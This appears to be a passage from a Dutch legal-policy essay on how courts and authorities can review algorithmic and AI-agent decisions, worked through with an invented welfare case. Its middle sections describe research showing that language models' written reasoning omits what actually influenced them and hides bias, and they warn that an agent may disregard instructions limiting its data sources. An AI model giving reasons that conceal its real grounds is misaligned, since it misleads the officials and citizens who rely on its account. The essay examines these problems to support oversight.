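De Poorter and Goossens agree with van Amerongen and Schuurmans that existing legal principles are enough to require authorities to explain their software, but the two pairs disagree about what judges should do next.

De Poorter and Goossens think an explanation is not enough, because the person challenging a decision still has to prove that it is unlawful. Knowing the data and their weights does not show whether a system discriminates, because discrimination usually becomes visible only across many cases. They also fear that if judges look only at procedure, an authority that has completed the right steps will win almost automatically.

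They therefore want judges to review the algorithmic rule itself, as judges can already review a regulation when someone appeals against a decision based on it. The judge would ask whether the rule is suitable for its purpose, whether it is necessary, and whether its effect on this person is proportionate. For DUO's extra points for vocational students, that would mean asking:

- whether type of education predicts misuse of the grant;
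- whether DUO could have found as much misuse without this criterion;
- whether the consequences for the student were a fair burden.

De Poorter and Goossens's argument is strongest for fully automated decisions. The system applies the same rule to everyone, so a judge who reviews one decision soon ends up reviewing the system. They also think a judge may annul a decision if the authority responded to an objection only by running the file through the same program again.

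Van Amerongen and Schuurmans see only a difference of degree between software and expert advice. Judges cannot tell whether a doctor or valuer is right either, so they check whether the expert was impartial and careful, whether the conclusion is understandable and whether the person affected could respond to it. Human advice can be harder to check than software. When a new zoning plan lowers the value of a house, the Council of State accepts that the valuer relies partly on experience and intuition. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans doubt that anyone would accept this from an algorithm.

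The cases also suggest that making a decision easier to check can make it less accurate. The UWV's old software for assessing disability had doctors score a person's limitations on 28 points. Judges could follow these scores, but doctors thought they looked more precise than was justified. Its replacement suited medical practice better, but the Central Appeals Tribunal found it too hard to check. Property valuation has a similar problem. Municipalities use a model based on many sales, then often defend the result in court with a valuer's report based on three. The three sales are easier to understand, but the valuer may have picked them strategically, and relying on the report gives the municipality less reason to improve its model.

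Van Amerongen and Schuurmans, however, are dissatisfied with current practice because they doubt that ordinary people can challenge a complex analysis on equal terms, even with an expert's help. Judges could therefore consider who made the choices in a system and how the authority tested its reliability.

That should be the minimum, because judges can ask for test results without new powers or mathematical training. A judge who had asked DUO for them would have learned how little evidence it had for its criteria.

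But a model can pass its reliability tests and still be unfair. Suppose it correctly predicts that single parents make more mistakes on a complicated form, and a city therefore searches their homes more often. A judge would need de Poorter and Goossens' questions to consider whether the city could have simplified the form or sent a reminder instead. For systems with such serious effects, the more thorough review is worth the effort.

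It would still depend on judges' willingness to use it, which the highest court lacked for years in the childcare cases.

Judges would also need stronger remedies. According to de Poorter and Goossens, judges can already refuse to apply a faulty algorithmic rule in the case before them, but they would need a statute to prohibit its use for everyone. De Poorter and Goossens also propose letting judges order an authority to monitor a system's effects over a set period. This proposal, which would also require a statute, is based on a duty that the German constitutional court imposes on legislators. Such monitoring could produce the group figures that a person cannot obtain from their own file alone.

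## Whether an AI agent's decisions could meet these requirements

None of the Dutch cases concerned an AI agent. The software in them calculated an amount, scored people or flagged files, and officials usually did the investigating. An agent can also do much of the investigating by searching registers and comparing the results, and it can then recommend a decision and draft the letter. Verboeket and van den Brink note that the Awb does not rule out a decision that comes directly from an algorithmic process. The requirements from the earlier cases would still apply, however. An authority could meet most of them by keeping good records and testing the agent. Human review would be harder, because an agent can produce recommendations much faster than officials can check them.

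### How an agent differs from the systems in the cases

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The authority describes the task in ordinary language and connects the model to tools, such as a search function for a register. The model chooses a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes the task.

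AERIUS ran the same calculation for every farm. An agent may take eight steps on one file and thirty on the next, and each result affects what it does afterwards. An agent also chooses some of the data it uses. DUO's formula always used age, distance and education, but an agent that finds an unexplained bank transfer might search the trade register, the vehicle register or the internet.

An agent also delivers its conclusions as text, and well-written text looks like finished work even when it is wrong. An official who receives a risk score of 0.83, by contrast, can see that it contains no reasons. Suppliers often replace their models, so the version that handled a file in March may be unavailable when the objection comes up in September.

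### What Dutch authorities use now

Dutch authorities use generative AI, which produces text or other content, mostly to help their staff. Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues (2025) found 81 applications in *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI*, a study by the research organisation TNO. Of these, 37 were in regular use and 29 were experiments. Officials were the intended users of 63 applications, and citizens were the intended users of 14. The largest group was 24 general-purpose chatbots for staff, while only three applications checked data.

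A year earlier TNO had found only eight, according to NL Digital Government, the government's English-language site on digital policy. The real growth was probably smaller, because the earlier count covered AI of every kind and TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* reports that authorities have become more willing to talk about their generative AI. The researchers relied on public information and a survey, and left out officials who use tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative. They stopped collecting data in June 2025, so the study can't show what authorities have done with agents since.

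Some of the pilots come close to decisions about people. WerkSaam, a regional organisation that helps people find work, tested a system that summarises intake interviews, suggests questions and recommends suitable support. The province of Noord-Brabant, which had granted the disputed farm permits, tried a chatbot that answered officials' questions about nitrogen and cited a document and page number for each answer. Both examples come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), a set of government answers to parliament. The state secretary wrote there that generative AI could support the assessment of applications, but knew of no authority that let it take decisions.

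In April 2026 another state secretary, Aerdts, told parliament that the TNO study had found no sign of frequent use of more autonomous assistants (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026)). Aerdts said the government's 2025 policy on generative AI, *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, also covers agents. An authority must therefore assess an agent's impact before using it and be clear about the public purpose it serves. Aerdts added that if an authority uses an agent in decision-making, there must always be meaningful human intervention. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR and the Dutch exceptions to it, which allow some decisions without human intervention. But it is a policy statement, and a person could not necessarily enforce it in court. The government promised to revise the policy before the end of 2026 to deal with agents explicitly.

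The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), regards many agents as still experimental. In its February 2026 report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, it warned that an agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's because the agent can act on them, for example by deleting data or paying the wrong person. It recommended giving each agent one specific task, which makes it easier to monitor. The AP also thought that the government's control of the risks needed to grow as much as its digital ambitions. It planned to publish guidance in 2026 on how the GDPR applies to generative AI (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

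### An invented welfare case

Suppose a city uses an agent to review welfare files. One file belongs to a woman who receives €1,300 a month. Her bank statements show that a neighbour has sent her €240 a month for six months. The agent searches the trade register for her name and finds a cleaning business. It infers that the neighbour is a client and that the woman has hidden €1,440 of income. It then recommends stopping her benefit and drafts a letter.

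In fact the neighbour is ill, and the money is for groceries she buys for him. The cleaning business belongs to another woman with the same name.

The agent sends 400 such recommendations a week to two officials, who have 72 working hours between them. If they do nothing else, they can spend 10.8 minutes on each recommendation.

### Keeping a record of choices, data and assumptions

The AERIUS test requires an authority to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind a computed decision. In the woman's case, the agent made a mistake of each kind. It chose to search by name instead of by citizen service number, found data about someone else, and assumed that regular payments from a person outside the family were wages.

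The Council of State's ruling on the Blankenburg motorway suggests how the city could divide up its disclosure. The agent's instructions, the model version and the list of registers it can search are the same for everyone, so the city could publish them once. The searches in the woman's file are specific to her, and the city should disclose them with the decision without waiting for her to ask. To do that, it needs to keep the following:

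| Record | In this case | How the woman could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Treat regular transfers from non-relatives as possible income | Argue that the rule is too broad |
| Model version and settings | The version the city used that day | Ask an expert to test the same version |
| Searches | Trade register, by surname and initial | Object that the city should have used her number |
| Results | A register extract with someone else's date of birth | Prove that the business is not hers |
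| Recommendation and draft letter | Stop the benefit because of €1,440 in income | Compare the draft with the final decision |
| Official's review | Time spent, documents opened, changes made | Dispute that anyone really checked |

The city must save the results as the agent received them, not only the search terms, because registers change and a later search may return something different. But the saved results also contain information about other people, such as the owner of the cleaning business, who doesn't know that her details are in a stranger's welfare file. The city could delete the results once the time for appeals has passed. The Council of State's ruling on the tax authority's data vault suggests that, until then, the city would have to search the agent's records too if the owner asked what information it holds about her.

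The city probably can't disclose how a commercial supplier trained the model. In the 2025 answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government suggested that clear documentation of a closed model's limitations and requirements in the purchase contract could help. Even the full training data would not show the woman why the agent flagged her. It would be more useful to know how often the agent was wrong in a test on files with known outcomes. The city can run such a test without the supplier's secrets.

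The SyRI law at least listed every type of data officials could link, but an agent that chooses its own sources from the open internet has no such limit. The city should therefore block the agent's access to every source the city has no legal basis to use. Instructing the agent to avoid those sources is weaker protection, because it might not follow the instruction.

The woman can ask for these records only if she knows that an agent worked on her file. Parliament asked the government to tell people when automated risk selection led to a decision about them. According to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a government letter of 10 July, central government will enter its risk-selection tools in the Algorithm Register and mention their use in its privacy statements by the end of 2026. It will not decide whether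 to inform people in individual decisions until it finishes studying algorithms and the Awb.

### Whether a rerun gives the same result

Entering the same figures into AERIUS twice should give the same result. A language model may give different answers to the same question, even with its randomness setting at zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports that an open model, sent one question 1,000 times at that setting, gave 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged.

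The cause was that servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, which produces tiny differences that can change which word the model chooses. He then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results. All 1,000 answers were identical, although the software ran more slowly.

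A city could make an agent's work repeatable if it ran an open model on its own computers and kept a copy of each version and of the agent's search results. If the model ran on a supplier's servers, the city would depend on the supplier to keep old versions available. Small differences also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, since one different word early on could lead the agent to search another register.

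An exact rerun would prove that the record is genuine, but it would repeat the mistake about the cleaning business. Running the file 20 times with the normal random variation would be more informative. If the agent recommended stopping the benefit in 12 runs and continuing it in 8, the official would know that the case was doubtful.

The city could also change one fact, such as the woman's place of birth, and run the file again. Journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model in a similar way. This is hard to do with an official, who will remember the file the second time. An agent can therefore be easier to check for discrimination in this way than the person it replaces.

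### Whether sound reasons are enough

The Awb requires reasons that can support the decision. One can argue that it doesn't matter how the agent reached them. The agent can write that the woman received €240 on six dates, attach the bank statements and cite the legal provision. An official can then check each point. If all of them are correct and together justify the decision, the woman has enough to dispute it and a judge has enough to review it.

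People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. An official may likewise distrust an applicant because of an accent and then sincerely cite a missing receipt as the reason.

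Checking the stated reasons would work well in the woman's case. The letter relies on the trade register, and an official who compared the dates of birth would see that the business was not hers. The official would also see that the proposed decision is too harsh. Even if the €240 were income, the city would need to explain why it had to stop the whole €1,300 instead of deducting €240. Article 3:4 of the Awb requires that explanation whether a person or an agent wrote the letter.

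A convincing letter may hide the real ground for suspicion. Several experiments show that models leave out things that influenced them when they explain their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

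The researchers had planted those hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary questions. When asked, for instance, whether one thing was larger than another and then whether the second was larger than the first, some models answered yes both times and gave plausible arguments for each answer. The paper puts the rate of such contradictory reasoning at 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well on this test but badly on the one with hints. How often a model's stated reasons mislead evidently depends on the task, so a city would have to measure it on welfare files.

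An experiment on hiring comes closer to the Dutch cases. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants whose details suggested different races or sexes. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such unstated influences in hiring, lending and university admissions. They found several, including language proficiency, which Rotterdam's welfare model had also used, and how formally an applicant wrote.

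These experiments mostly used models that are now outdated, but newer models are no easier to check. In early December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The argument for checkable reasons is the stronger one for the decision itself. If the woman had hidden €1,440, the bank statements would prove it, whatever first led the agent to investigate her. But an agent also decides how thoroughly to investigate each person. It might look briefly at the bank statements of people born in the Netherlands and search five registers for everyone else. Every recommendation could then be factually correct and well reasoned, and the city would still be discriminating, as in Almelo, where the couple really did own the land.

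If the agent searched more on some groups than others, neither the letters nor the officials' checks would reveal it, because officials see only the files in which the agent found something. The city would need to compare the searches across all files. If the agent ran an average of 14 searches on each person born abroad and 8 on each other person, the city would have to explain the difference. There is no breakdown for an agent like the one for Amsterdam's Smart Check model, but Amsterdam found that model's bias mainly by comparing groups, and the same comparison works for an agent.

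The law also sometimes requires more than a sound justification. If the agent's decision were solely automated, the European court's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling would require an explanation of the procedure the city had "actually applied". An account the model wrote afterwards would not be enough without records to confirm it. If an official took the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act could still entitle the woman to an explanation of the agent's role, once that article starts to apply.

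### What an official can check in eleven minutes

The two officials in the example may have everything that meaningful review requires except time. If one of them needs two minutes to read the recommendation, five for six months of bank statements and two for the register extract, less than two minutes remain to decide and record the reasons. The official might notice the wrong date of birth, but would have no time to phone the woman and learn about the groceries.

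If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 400 recommendations a week takes 133 hours, which would occupy nearly four officials working 36-hour weeks. With two officials, the city should limit the agent to 216 recommendations a week.

Dutch experiments give some reason to trust officials with algorithmic advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Some received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. In three studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

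The second study, with 904 participants, did find that people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

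In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) examined whether people notice bad advice from software. Participants made government decisions without software, with advice from fixed rules, or with advice from machine learning. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. Overall, the software helped people make more correct decisions. Experience and understandable advice helped them catch the software's mistakes, but even experienced participants missed some.

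A less encouraging European Commission study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Each had too little information to see the pattern of discrimination, as does an official who reviews one welfare file at a time.

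None of these experiments tested an agent that submits a finished letter with sources. Such a letter may make mistakes easier to find, because the official can open the sources, but it may also be more persuasive than it should be. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not the advice was correct. Their participants judged product reviews and answered logic questions, so the effect on welfare officials may differ.

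Greater accuracy would reduce the number of wrong recommendations but make the remaining ones harder to catch. If 95% of the 400 weekly recommendations are right, 20 are wrong, and if the officials catch half of those, about ten people a week wrongly lose their benefit. At 99%, only four are wrong, but each official then sees about two mistakes among 200 files, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

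The city could reduce the problem by having the agent message the woman to ask what the €240 is for before it recommends anything. Her answer would give the official something to check. The city may hold a hearing even where the Awb lets it skip one. Asking everyone is a lot of work for officials with 400 files but little for an agent, though people who don't respond to digital messages would still need a letter or a phone call.

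The benefit should also continue until an official has reviewed the file. If the city's system suspends payment as soon as the agent makes its recommendation, the woman may be unable to pay her rent before anyone reads her answer. Such an automatic suspension would be hard to defend under the AP's conditions for automated selection without a specific law.

### When one error reaches other systems

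Suppose the official misses the mistake, and the words "has income from a cleaning business" remain in the woman's file. The city's tax department uses another agent to assess requests for relief from local taxes. That agent reads the file and recommends refusing her €400 in relief. A third agent, which helps with debt counselling, then includes the cleaning income in her budget.

The advisory division of the Raad van State warned in 2018 that the consequences of errors in files shared between authorities are almost impossible to reverse. It also noted that the citizen has to show that a mistake was made. The authorities it studied mostly passed on data in fixed fields, such as an address. An agent can pass on a conclusion in its own words, and the next agent may rephrase it. The tax department's file might contain only the words "applicant is self-employed", with no mention of the trade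 register. Correcting the welfare file would not change those words, and a search for "cleaning" would not find them.

The GDPR normally requires the city to correct the mistake everywhere, so the city has to know which files the conclusion reached. Each statement an agent adds to a file should carry a reference to its source and a record of every system that has read it. When the city withdraws the link between the woman and the cleaning business, it can find the tax and debt files and have officials reconsider them. A simpler precaution would be to keep an agent's conclusions out of shared files until an official has confirmed them.

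The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly warns that several agents working together can produce results nobody intended, even if each is safe alone. Testing the welfare agent and the tax agent separately would not reveal that one uses the other's guess as fact. The city would have to put a known error into the first agent and check how far it spreads.

Even then, the woman may need to object to the refusal of tax relief separately, and before its own deadline.

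### Agents for people who want to object

The woman could use an agent too. It could explain the city's letter, request the record of searches, spot the wrong date of birth and draft an objection within minutes. It could also track deadlines and court fees, to prevent the kind of formal mistake that made some childcare parents lose their appeals. It could draft separate objections to the welfare and tax decisions.

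It would also carry risks. To help the woman, the agent would need her letters and bank statements, and perhaps access to her government accounts. The AP warned in February 2026 about serious security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, and the state secretary advised against using experimental agents on systems with sensitive data, according to the Tweede Kamer. Language models can also invent facts. An objection that cites a nonexistent court ruling may distract the official from the error that would have won the case, the wrong date of birth.

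Making it easier to object could give the city far more work. Suppose the officials approve 360 of the 400 recommendations each week and 5% of the people affected object, which makes 18 objections. If each takes four hours, including a hearing, they take 72 hours a week, as much as the original reviews. If agents raise the share of people who object to 30%, there will be 108 objections and 432 hours of work, enough for twelve officials.

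Some of these additional objections will be weak, but others will come from people with good grounds who previously gave up, so the city can't treat the increase simply as abuse. Charging a fee or making the form harder would mainly deter people who have no agent. The city could save more work by sending its officials fewer doubtful recommendations.

The authority will also be tempted to let an agent answer the objections. Authorities already use generative AI to support objection procedures, according to the government's 2025 answers. Using it to summarise documents or find similar cases seems harmless if an official reads the objection and decides. But if an agent reassesses its own recommendation, it may repeat the assumption about the neighbour's payments. In de Poorter and Goossens's view, a judge could then annul the decision.

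An agent might do more good by reading all 108 objections together. If 30 of them involve a business that belongs to someone else with the same name as the objector, the city can switch to searching by citizen service number and check every earlier file in which the agent searched by name, which would also help people who never objected.
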